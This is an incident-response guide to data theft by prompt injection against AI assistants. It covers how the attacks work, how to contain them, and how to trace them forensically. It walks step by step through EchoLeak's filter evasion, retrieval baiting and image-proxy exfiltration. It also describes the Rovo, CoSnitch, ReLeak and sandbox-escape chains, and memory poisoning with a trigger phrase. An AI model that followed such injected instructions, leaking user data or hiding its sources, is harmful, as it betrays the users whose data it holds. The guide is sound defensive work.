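# Responding to Data Theft by Prompt Injection: Scoping Exposed Data, Rotating Credentials and Revising Guardrails

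## How injected text makes an AI application leak data

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The text can be in an email, web page, support ticket or uploaded file that an assistant reads, and the user may never see it. If the assistant also has access to private documents, an attacker can use the injected text to exfiltrate data, which means transferring it to someone not entitled to it.

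An organisation that suspects such a theft must do the usual work of responding to a data breach: stop the leak, find out how the attacker got in, establish what data was taken, replace stolen passwords and keys, and decide whom to tell. The unfamiliar part is that the theft can look like normal use. The assistant reads a document, looks something up, and writes an answer or opens a web page, all of which it routinely does for legitimate reasons.

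### How an application assembles its context

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it has no access to a mailbox or files. The application around the model determines which text goes in. All the text the model has when it produces an output is its context.

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant what the team decided about a supplier contract. The application builds the model's input, starting with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It adds the employee's question and usually any earlier conversation. It then searches the mailbox and shared drives for passages that seem related to the question and adds them to the input, a step called retrieval. These documents were not in the model's training data, so without retrieval its answer would only be a guess.

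Many assistants are now agents, in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request, fetches background documents if it has a store of them, and in some designs reasons about the next step. It then generates a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as a search, a file read or an email. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. The loop may repeat many times for one question, and each pass may bring in text by another author.

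Wang and colleagues class the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and the retrieval store and training data as partly trusted. Yet all the text the model receives while running goes into one context. Applications label some parts as instructions and others as data, but the model processes everything, including the labels, as one continuous sequence of text. An attacker can imitate the labels or write in a suitably official tone.

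SQL injection, an older attack on databases, also puts commands into fields meant for data. Programmers can block it by checking that each field has the expected form. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that natural language has no fixed form to check against. For example, the command "Please collect the project files before Friday" could appear in an ordinary email.

Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside retrieved documents, and they can put filters in front of it that catch some injections. These measures make a successful attack less likely but don't prevent every one. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was at once trustworthy, useful and fast. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem that "you 'solve' and move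 on". A carefully configured assistant can still leak data, so a responder can't rule out a leak just because the filter was switched on.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who writes a prompt that gets the model to break its safety or confidentiality rules, and any leaked data appears on that user's screen. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive through the input field, where the user's own requests go. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model reads while working, without ever using the application. The victim is the user whose request brings that material into the context.

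Security writers often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which Fogel and Lisichkin (2025) criticise in *Anatomy of an Indirect Prompt Injection* because it hides distinct risks. Reddy and Gujral, for example, list "DAN" as a prompt injection, although it is a jailbreak in which ChatGPT users got round content filters with a role-play prompt. This confusion can lead investigators to suspect the wrong person. Suppose an employee's session shows the assistant searching for passwords and sending them to an unknown site. The employee is a suspect if this was a jailbreak, but if it was an indirect injection, the employee did nothing wrong and the evidence is in a document the assistant read.

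Some links carry a prompt in their address. Clicking one opens the assistant with the attacker's words already in the input field, and Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a variant for Microsoft Copilot in which the prompt also ran automatically as the page loaded. This is technically direct injection, but in the conversation record the attacker's words may look like something the user typed, and only the link shows that they weren't.

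### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a short commentary on a security report of the same title, names three conditions that must all hold for an injection to steal data: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". A chatbot that reads hostile web pages but has no access to private data has none to leak. Injected text may make an assistant with access to a personnel archive produce a strange answer, but the attacker will not receive it if the assistant has no way to send data out.

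Each condition is broader than it first looks. Access extends beyond the file on the screen to whatever the assistant could open on the user's behalf, including outside services the user has connected. Any inbox that accepts mail from strangers is enough to create exposure. The conditions also need not hold in the same session. Some assistants keep a memory that carries over from one conversation to the next, so an instruction that enters it on Monday can still be there when the assistant opens private data on Friday.

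### Exit routes and the traces they leave

Of the conditions for a leak, a route for data to leave is the easiest for organisations to misjudge, because an assistant usually has several such routes and only some of them look like sending data.

The simplest route out for stolen data is the application's visible answer, but this works only when an outsider can read it, as with a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that replies in a public ticket. The next simplest is a link. The model writes an answer containing a web address with the stolen data added to the end, and when the user clicks, the attacker's server records the full address. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put the results into a link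 as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

An image can leak data without the user clicking anything. The browser fetches images automatically when it displays an answer, which sends any data attached to an image's address to the server that hosts the image.

An agent that can open web pages can leak data without using the user's browser. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, a crafted email in a connected Gmail account contained visually hidden instructions to collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request left from the supplier's servers, so investigators might find no record of it in the user's browser or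 on the company's own machines.

Agents also write emails, calendar entries, comments and shared files, and any of these can carry data out if an outsider can read it. Agents run code too, normally inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what the code can reach. Lahav (2026) showed in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that a malicious document could lead to an escape from Copilot's sandbox. The attacker then had a live channel into the conversation and could send a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next. In a case like that, the attacker may have requested more than the instructions in the original document did.

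| Exit route | How the data leaves | Log that would show it | Who holds the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | An outsider reads the reply | Conversation transcript | The application's operator, or the supplier of a hosted service |
| Link the user clicks | Data in the link's address | Transcript with the original link; browser history and web proxy log for the click | Operator or supplier for the transcript; the user's organisation for the click |
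| Image that loads automatically | Data in the image's address | Unrendered model output; browser or proxy log; server log of any service that forwards the request | Operator or supplier for the output; the user's organisation for the browser; the forwarding service for the last leg |
| Web request by the agent | Data in the address or body of the request | Trajectory log (the record of the agent's steps) and the egress log of the servers it runs on | The supplier for a hosted agent; the organisation for one it runs itself |
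| Message or record the agent writes | Text in an email, ticket, file or comment | Sent mail and the audit log of the application that received the text | Usually the organisation, through its administrator tools |
| Code the agent runs | A network connection from the script | Execution and network logs of the sandbox or machine | The supplier for a hosted sandbox; the organisation for its own machines |

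The table shows where to look, but a record may be missing because nobody switched logging on or the retention period has passed. Unless the organisation decrypts and inspects its web traffic, a proxy log includes the name of the site a browser contacted but omits the rest of the address, where the stolen data would be. The attacker's server has a complete copy, but responders seldom see it.

### EchoLeak, step by step

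Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, gave the name EchoLeak to an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak shows how the parts of such an attack work together and how many separate safeguards can fail in one chain. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, the original account by the team's head, Ravia (2025), gives the most detail.

The attacker needed only to send an email to an employee whose company used Copilot. Microsoft used classifiers to detect injections and keep them from reaching the model. The researchers got past the classifiers by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot.

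Copilot then had to load the email into its context. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches that person's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Such search systems commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages closest in meaning to the question. Ravia assumed for simplicity that Copilot worked this way, since Microsoft had not published the details. A short email on one subject would match only questions about that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each under a different everyday heading such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in every section. Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics.

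At that point the context contained both the attacker's email and the company's internal material. In the email, the attacker instructed the model to put the most sensitive information from the context into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation steers the model towards data from inside it without the user's consent.

Copilot was supposed to strip links to outside sites from its answers. Its filter recognised the usual link notation but missed a less common one, in which the address appears separately from the link text. An attacker could therefore steal data if the user clicked such a link. When the researchers used the same notation for an image, the browser fetched it automatically, without a click.

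The last barrier was the Copilot page's content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were, and some of those fetch outside pages on request. A SharePoint service would do so only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service had no such requirement. The browser requested the image through Teams, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the data in the address.

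The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot left the email out of the sources in its answer. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed something like a broken link or image.

Ravia says the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context: the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the question, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An investigator at the victim company could have found the email in the mailbox and perhaps a harmless-looking browser request to a Microsoft address. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attacker's server would receive a request from either Microsoft's machines or the victim's address. If it came from Microsoft's machines, Microsoft holds the decisive log. The email's date would also be a poor guide to the date of the theft, since "zero-click" means only that the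 victim need not open or click anything. The data leaves when the employee next asks Copilot a question that brings up the email, which could be weeks later and happen more than once.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, completed a fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on June 11. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Customers had little to do or check, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

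Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, though their own timeline records no use outside the research. The Copilot flaw of February 2024 had already leaked data, but it required a click, whereas EchoLeak required only that the victim keep using the product.

### The Rovo and Copilot findings of 2026

In August 2026 the security firm PromptArmor described a shorter attack chain in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. Rovo is the AI agent in Atlassian's workplace products, which include the ticket system Jira and the document system Confluence. In the attack, a user uploads a guide found online, which contains a hidden injection, and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo gathers tickets and documents, appends their contents to the attacker's web address and opens the resulting address with its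 own page-fetching tool, without requesting approval. Any data Rovo can access is at risk, including data in connected outside services.

The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because the setting disabled searching but not the tool for opening pages. For responders, a settings page is therefore weak evidence that data could not have leaked by a particular route. When the user reopened the chat later, it showed the suggested ticket changes but no sign of the theft, so responders cannot rely on the chat window in place of the trajectory log. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on May 23, followed up for more than two months without a substantive reply, and then published while the flaw was still open. Rovo also displayed images from model output, which PromptArmor lists as a second way for data to leak.

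CoSnitch, which Varonis published on August 18, 2026, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. One click on a crafted link ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session. The prompt could search connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive, encode what it found, and have Copilot fetch a web address containing the result. In one test, the attack extracted a password that somebody had emailed in plain text. Because of the encoding, searching the logs for the password itself would find nothing.

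Varonis also found that a web page could write instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize it. Those instructions remained after passwords were changed and all sessions were ended. Varonis states that this left no log entry that security tools would flag, and that the only record was in Copilot's memory settings. The firm sells monitoring software and has a commercial interest in such gaps, but a responder can check the memory settings in a few minutes. Microsoft had known of CoSnitch since December 2025 and released its patches on the day of publication. TechRadar reported in *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, under the number CVE-2026-24301.

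In December 2026, the EchoLeak team, by now part of Cato Networks, returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot with three more zero-click attack chains, each starting from an email (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data left through an image address, a saved file link and code, and that a documented block on outbound traffic from the sandbox failed. In the image variant, the data reached the attacker through Bing, Microsoft's search engine (Nexo Causal, 2026, *ReLeak*), which is similar to the 2025 route through Teams. Microsoft patched the three chains between September 17 and November 15. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

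### How common such thefts are

All the cases described so far were researchers' demonstrations. For EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak, the finders or Microsoft said they knew of no exploitation, and the ShadowLeak disclosure included no evidence of a campaign against real victims. Criminal cases exist, including the theft of publishing credentials from the coding tool Cline, but little information about them is public.

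OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has made the largest attempt to count incidents. OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications, as earlier editions did. Practitioners' votes determined the earlier rankings. The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that for this edition it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them (86%) contained enough detail to classify. Ranked by those records alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten.

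OWASP's explanation for the low count, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would also be low if such thefts were rare, or if they were common and went unnoticed, which is easy to believe given the missing traces in Rovo and ShadowLeak. Some thefts by injection might also be recorded as disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second on the list and for which, by OWASP's account, votes and incidents agree closely.

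Counts can also overstate theft, because vulnerability databases record flaws whether or not a criminal ever used them. Incident collections can further blur the distinction between a flaw and an attack. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes CoSnitch as an "incident" because researchers had demonstrated it. Another entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, describes flaws that the firm Capsule Security discovered in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce as "exploited in practice". AI wrote the explanations in both entries. The OWASP total of 7,714 is therefore best read as a count of reports about AI security and harm, an unknown share of which involve thefts from real victims.

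Another approach is to search for the injections themselves. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Software first looked for typical phrases, a model then judged the intent of each hit, and people reviewed the results. Most raw hits were harmless, and many of them came from articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to steer AI summaries towards a business, and text meant to keep AI agents off a site. Only a small number aimed to steal data, and those were crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute figures, so the rise could be from a very low base.

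In the same month, the security company Forcepoint reported ten injections found on live websites. One contained instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer, and another contained a request for a secret API key, a password that programs use. But the text requesting the key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, and other pages contained instructions to write a poem about corn or repeat the word "cows". Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, takes the ten injections as proof that criminals are already using the technique, but names no victims. Google's reading, that people are mostly experimenting, fits both sets of examples better.

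That may be changing. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks, and Google expects attempts to become more numerous and more skilled. Surveys of public web pages would detect only part of that growth because they cannot cover the inboxes, ticket queues and shared drives where an injection like EchoLeak's would be.

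## The first hours: stopping the leak without destroying the evidence

A security team is more likely to notice the effects of an injection than the injected text. The team may see an odd web request or a key used where it shouldn't be, and must decide quickly whether an AI application is the cause. Delay lets more data out, but a hasty reset can delete the only record of what the application did.

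### How a suspected leak comes to light

An egress alert, which flags traffic leaving the application for an outside address, usually gives responders the most to work with because it normally includes a time and a destination. But it only fires if the destination looks unusual. An alert for unknown sites would have missed EchoLeak's request, which went to a Microsoft address that the browser's rules allowed.

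Users may report a broken image, an unfamiliar link or an answer containing material they didn't ask for. Support staff can easily dismiss these as glitches. In the Rovo attack, the reopened chat showed nothing the user could have reported.

Outside researchers usually report a flaw rather than a theft, and the organisation must then check whether anyone else used the flaw first. Sometimes they report the theft itself. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a case study of the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which did not involve AI. A former Amazon cloud employee took data on more than 106 million people. The bank had logged the intrusion, but no alert flagged the logs, and it learned of the theft from an outsider.

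The use of a stolen key is a late sign of theft, because the attacker already has the data by then and may have had it for weeks. It may show up as a sign-in from an unknown address, or as an alert from a canary token, a fake secret planted to trigger an alert when someone uses it.

Many of the detection signals in OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) are signs of an attacker typing into the application, such as rapid prompts, slightly reworded attempts and similar prompts from several accounts. An indirect injection may produce none of these, because the victim is an employee asking ordinary questions. Confidential data in an answer and unexpected outbound connections, which the guide also lists, are better signs of indirect injection.

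### Telling an injection from other faults

OWASP wrote its guide for security staff who lack deep knowledge of AI. The guide divides an AI system into four layers and, for each, separates signs of an attack on the AI from signs of an ordinary intrusion. The table lists some of these signs.

| Layer | Signs of an attack on the AI | Signs of an ordinary intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the trained network and its training data | Sudden loss of accuracy; changed behaviour after retraining | Missing or corrupted model files after unauthorised access |
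| Implementation: the code and pipelines that build and serve the model | Unexpected changes to AI code; a surge of queries designed to copy the model | Unauthorised use of an API key; a hijacked developer account pushing updates |
| System: storage, computing power and network | Outbound connections by unusual protocols; heavy processor use with no legitimate job | Break-in to cloud resources; cryptocurrency-mining malware |
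| Runtime: live inputs, outputs and behaviour | Confidential data in answers; unusual patterns of queries | Unauthorised code execution; processes gaining extra privileges |

A theft by injection would normally show up at the runtime layer, but the categories overlap. Code execution counts as an ordinary intrusion, but in the ChatMate attack on Copilot it began with a malicious document. OWASP describes a similar case involving MathGPT, a prototype that used a language model to write and run code for maths problems. Researchers' prompts made it print the secrets stored in its environment, including an API key. OWASP attributes that leak to both the injection at the runtime layer and the poorly isolated code execution at the implementation layer.

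Confidential data can appear in an answer for reasons other than prompt injection. To narrow down the cause, a responder can take one suspicious session and compare the user's request, the material the application retrieved and the actions that followed.

A prompt injection leaves an outsider's text in the context, followed by a tool call or web address that the user's request doesn't explain. A model error involves no such text, and the output often matches no real record. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, described a refund policy for bereaved travellers that didn't exist, with no attacker involved. A permissions fault exposes real data in response to an ordinary question, because the assistant can open files the user should not see. The same user may find those files through normal search. An account takeover usually leaves a sign-in from an unfamiliar device or place, and often activity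 outside the assistant.

These causes can occur together. An attacker may use an injection to steal a password and then use the password to take over an account, so evidence of a takeover doesn't rule out an injection.

Running the suspicious prompt again in the live application could send the data out a second time. A harmless result would also prove little, because a model generally doesn't give exactly the same output for the same input, as the Coalition for Secure AI notes. A safer test uses an isolated copy of the application with fake data and no outside connection. Private data in the context and an unexplained outbound request are reason enough to begin containment without waiting for the test result.

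### The order of the first actions

The coalition, a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends taking forensic copies before containment. For a suspected leak that has paused, or that responders can watch closely, a sensible order is:

1. Copy the evidence most likely to disappear. This includes the open conversation, the agent's memory, any files in its sandbox and, above all, the context, which the application assembles afresh for each answer and may not store. The coalition's list also includes the system prompt, the model's settings and raw output, the records of tool calls and the state of the search index. If a supplier runs the assistant, the organisation should ask it immediately to preserve its logs.

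2. Cut egress. This comes before any search for the guilty tool because one block can close several routes while leaving the application's state intact. What to block depends on the route: for an agent's web requests, the server's outside connection; for images, their display in the application. The block also needs a test, since Rovo could still open pages after an administrator had switched off web search.

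3. Disable the affected tool or connector. A connector links the assistant to a data source such as a mailbox or shared drive. Turning it off stops the assistant collecting more private data, which matters if responders have missed an exit route.

4. Quarantine the injected source. Responders move the email, file or page out of the assistant's reach but keep the original with its dates and sender details. This step comes later because they may not yet know which document is responsible. If they do know, they can do it at once.

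5. Suspend the affected sessions. Ending a session may erase temporary files and the conversation's working state, and it does nothing about a document that the next session could retrieve. With the routes closed and the copies made, little is lost by waiting until this point.

The Coalition for Secure AI also advises responders to document each containment action and keep a chain of custody, a record of who handled the evidence and when. Without these records, an investigator may mistake a responder's change for the attacker's. The copies need protection because they contain the prompts and documents the attacker wanted. OWASP warns that storing users' prompts for analysis can raise privacy concerns.

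If responders ask an AI assistant to summarize the copied material, the injected text could affect that assistant too. The coalition warns that AI forensic tools can be attacked and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

### When to cut access before copying

If data is still leaving, responders should block outbound traffic before copying evidence. The same applies when an attacker is sending commands through a live channel, as in ChatMate, or when an agent is about to send a batch of messages. Another minute of logging may help the investigation, but customer records stolen during that minute can't be recovered.

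The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance doesn't consistently follow its own rule here. Its sample playbook for prompt injection goes straight from detection to containment, which means suspending the session, filtering the retrieved document or taking the agent offline, depending on how the injection arrived. An alert with the trace data follows, but the playbook has no separate copying step. That order is reasonable for an automated response to a live attack, provided the system already records its activity elsewhere.

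Responders can cut access first without destroying much evidence. Blocking a server's network connection leaves its memory and files in place, while restarting or deleting the server may erase them. An administrator can disable a connector without deleting its configuration. If two measures would stop the leak equally fast, responders should choose the one they can reverse.

A quiet period doesn't show that the leak is over, because an email like EchoLeak's could cause another theft the next time someone asks the assistant a question. Responders have time to copy the volatile evidence quickly, but not to copy every mailbox in full while the assistant stays in use. If egress controls are weak and the exit route is unknown, the safest choice is to switch off the assistant for everyone whose questions might retrieve the email.

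A shutdown also disrupts work, especially if the assistant handles customer requests or urgent tasks. The coalition's role matrix makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An organisation that assigns this responsibility beforehand can avoid arguing about it during a leak.

### Containment by type of application

Which parts need isolating depends on how the application works. The table lists the Coalition for Secure AI's short-term measures alongside the evidence at risk and the ways a leak could continue.

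| Application | The coalition's measures | Copy first | How data could still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Check inputs, filter content, reduce the temperature setting | Conversation, system prompt, raw output | Links or images in answers |
| Chatbot with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | Memory entries with their dates; full history | A poisoned entry in another user's memory or a shared one |
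| Application with retrieval | Quarantine the data source, validate what the search returns | The document and its index entry | Another copy of the document |
| Agent | Disable tools, strengthen authorisation, check that access is no wider than the task needs | Trajectory log, tool results, sandbox files | A tool that the off switch doesn't cover |

For an agent that also uses retrieval, the coalition combines these measures and adds attention to the interfaces between the parts.

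For a plain chatbot, turning off links and images would do more to stop the leak than lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. A lower temperature makes answers more predictable, but it doesn't remove the attacker's text from the context or block the route by which data gets out.

Purging conversation history could delete evidence that the coalition elsewhere tells responders to keep, so they should export the history first. In a retrieval system, quarantining one document is quick and leaves the rest of the service running, but it works only if responders have found every copy. Disabling the whole data source is safer while they search for copies.

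An agent has the most routes by which data can leave, mainly through its tools. Responders should switch off every tool that can reach an outside address or write something an outsider can read, then restore tools one at a time. This includes "read-only" tools that fetch web pages, because fetching a page can also send data out.

### Why a reset may not end the leak

Starting a new session clears the current context, but the attacker's instructions come back if the application builds the next context from a memory or index that contains them. This is why CoSnitch's memory entries survived both a password change and the ending of all sessions.

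A search index often holds its own copies of passages from each document, so deleting the original file may leave those copies available until the index is next updated. For an index poisoned through the labels attached to its entries, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing the suspect item, reviewing it and regenerating the index from checked material. The same approach suits a document containing an injection.

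The coalition describes two research attacks that show why poisoned memory entries are hard to find. In MINJA, the attacker uses an agent as an ordinary customer would, without direct access to its memory. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write misleading reasoning into its memory. When another user later asks about a particular patient or product, the agent retrieves that reasoning as an example to follow. If users share a memory, resetting only the victim's session leaves the bad entry in place.

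AGENTPOISON plants records that an agent retrieves when a request contains a short trigger phrase. Across three test agents, the trigger brought up the planted records at least 82% of the time, and the full attack succeeded at least 63% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%. A routine check after a reset would be unlikely to include the trigger, so a poisoned agent could pass it.

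The attacks in both experiments produced wrong recommendations and unsafe actions, such as deleting health records, rather than data theft, but instructions to send data out could persist by the same mechanism. Before restoring service, responders should examine entries written since the suspected injection and remove the bad ones, checking shared stores as well as the victim's own. If they can't date the injection, they risk restoring it with an older backup.

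### Injection through an unapproved tool

In March 2026 Microsoft published a scenario about an application that the security team had never approved. A finance analyst receives an email with a link to a trusted news site. The page is genuine, but the attacker has added an instruction after a # sign at the end of the link. Browsers use this part of an address, called the fragment, to find a place on a page, and they don't send it to the site's server.

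The analyst asks an AI tool to summarise the article. The tool puts the whole link into the model's prompt, including the fragment, which contains a hidden instruction to make the summary highly negative. The analyst has done nothing unsafe and sees only a normal-looking summary. The scenario builds on HashJack, an earlier demonstration of instructions hidden in fragments.

Microsoft states that the summariser sends no data out in this scenario. The injection's harm is a misleading summary that could affect a financial decision. A responder would still need to check whether the summariser could open web pages or read company files, because if it could, a different instruction in the same place might have caused a leak.

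The best evidence is the original email with its complete link. The news site's log would lack the fragment because the browser never sent it, and a web proxy on the company's network would normally lack it too. The summariser's supplier may have the full prompt, but the organisation may have no contractual right to a copy. Responders should therefore save the email and the summary before blocking the tool, then look for the same link in other mailboxes and find out who relied on the summary.

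Microsoft's playbook has five steps: find out which AI tools staff use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and maintain oversight. Each relies on Microsoft products, such as a cloud-app monitor that detects unapproved tools and audit logs that trace prompts and document access. Only the investigation step is mainly about response. The others work best if they are in place before the analyst clicks, and an organisation may have no record of prompts from a tool it wasn't monitoring.

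The playbook's outcomes are also too optimistic. Microsoft writes that with content filters and guardrails in place, hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries or reveal sensitive context". EchoLeak got past Microsoft's own filters, so a responder shouldn't close a case just because those controls were in place.

### NIST's guidance for attacks on AI

SP 800-61, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is widely used guidance on responding to security incidents. Its third revision, issued in April 2025, ties incident response to NIST's broader framework for managing cybersecurity risk (NIST, 2025). The Coalition for Secure AI considers that revision a sound foundation for AI incidents and adds AI-specific measures to it.

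NIST has treated the matter as open. At a workshop on May 14, 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked in *AI Incident Management* whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. They put prompt injection under "AI under attack", a category for incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its information. They put misuse and malfunction in a separate category.

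They also announced two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI, which include data theft by prompt injection. The other would recommend ways to address misuse and malfunction, focusing on national security and public safety.

The workstream on attacks has yet to produce revised guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, announced a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The bulletin lists updating SP 800-61 as future work, along with evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the workshop used "AI".

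More has been published on the other workstream. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It concerns agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. A footnote classes actions caused by an injection as instructed, because an attacker directed them, and so does not treat injection as the primary cause of such an incident.

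Some of the practices still help against injection. The agencies recommend routing an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and building a way to stop the agent quickly. Both must be in place before a leak for responders to cut off outbound traffic within minutes. Many organisations may not be ready. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises on data incidents, wrote in an October opinion piece, *Thought for the week*, that few had updated their response playbooks for AI.

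## Finding the injected text and where it entered

After the leak has stopped, investigators have to find the text that caused it. Until they do, the assistant may still be able to read the email or web page containing that text, and nobody can say whose assistants have already read it. Investigators usually start with a request that left the network and trace it back through the application's records.

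### The records to collect

The Coalition for Secure AI lists what an AI application should log. These records matter most for tracing an injection:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | The order of events, and whose access the application was using |
| Full prompt | What the model had in its context, including text the user never saw |
| System prompt and its version | Which standing instructions applied at the time |
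| Model name and version | Whether the model has changed since the incident |
| Raw output | Links, image addresses and tool requests before the application displayed or removed them |
| Identifiers of retrieved documents | Which emails, files or pages the application added to the context |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results | What the agent did, and where it sent data |
| Session and trace identifiers | Which entries in different logs belong to the same conversation |

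A document's identifier is of little use if the document has changed since the theft. An attacker who controls a web page can delete the instruction afterwards, and a colleague may innocently edit a shared file. The log therefore needs to include a copy of the retrieved text, or at least a version number that leads to one. Keeping full prompts creates a privacy risk because they contain personal data.

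Investigators can't replace a missing answer by running the same prompt again, because the model may answer differently. An agent may also act differently. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. They point out that the model, the machine it runs on and the changing context all influence which tool the agent picks, so the same request can leave different traces. Even a rerun that leaks data can't replace the original output as evidence that the document caused this theft, because it shows only that the document can cause one.

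Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared the copies to see which files had changed. The session transcript was the most informative source. It contains the conversation, the model's recorded reasoning and the tool calls. Older copies of the configuration file showed earlier settings and permissions, and the agent's memory was stored in text files and a small database.

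Most of this evidence was in one hidden folder, but OpenClaw wrote its running logs to the system's temporary folder, which many machines clear on restart. An investigator who copied only the hidden folder would miss the logs. OpenClaw also gives each exchange within a session its own run identifier. Because a session can stay open across many interactions, the run identifier shows more precisely than the session what the agent was doing when the data left.

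### Working back from the outbound request

Suppose an egress alert shows that an agent's server opened a page on an unknown site at 2:07 p.m., with a long string of characters at the end of the address. An investigator could trace the request like this:

1. Find the tool call. Search the trajectory log for the site's name around that time. A search for the stolen data itself may find nothing, because the agent may have encoded it, as in CoSnitch.

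2. Compare the call with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of complaints about late deliveries, the agent had no obvious reason to open an outside page.

3. List everything that entered the context before the call. This includes retrieved documents, tool results, memory entries and earlier messages. Anything that arrived later can't have caused the call.

4. Search that material for the site's name. The model probably got the address from something it read, so a document containing it is the first suspect.

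5. Read the suspect document in its raw form, including any text that the normal display hides. Its instructions should match what the agent did, such as which files it opened and in what order.

The search in step 4 can fail if the attacker split or encoded the address, or if the document sent the agent to a second page that contained it. The investigator then has to read the remaining material, starting with whatever came from outside the organisation.

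A leak like EchoLeak involves no tool call, because the user's browser fetches the image. The trace therefore starts from the raw answer that contains the image's address and continues from step 2.

The order of events in a log doesn't prove that one caused another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, gives the example of a log showing that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email. Such a log doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

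The agent's explanation can also mislead. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that checks risky tool calls, accounts for agents that follow an instruction in a document but attribute the resulting value to the user. An investigator should check every document the agent retrieved before the call, including those it didn't cite.

### Automating the backward trace

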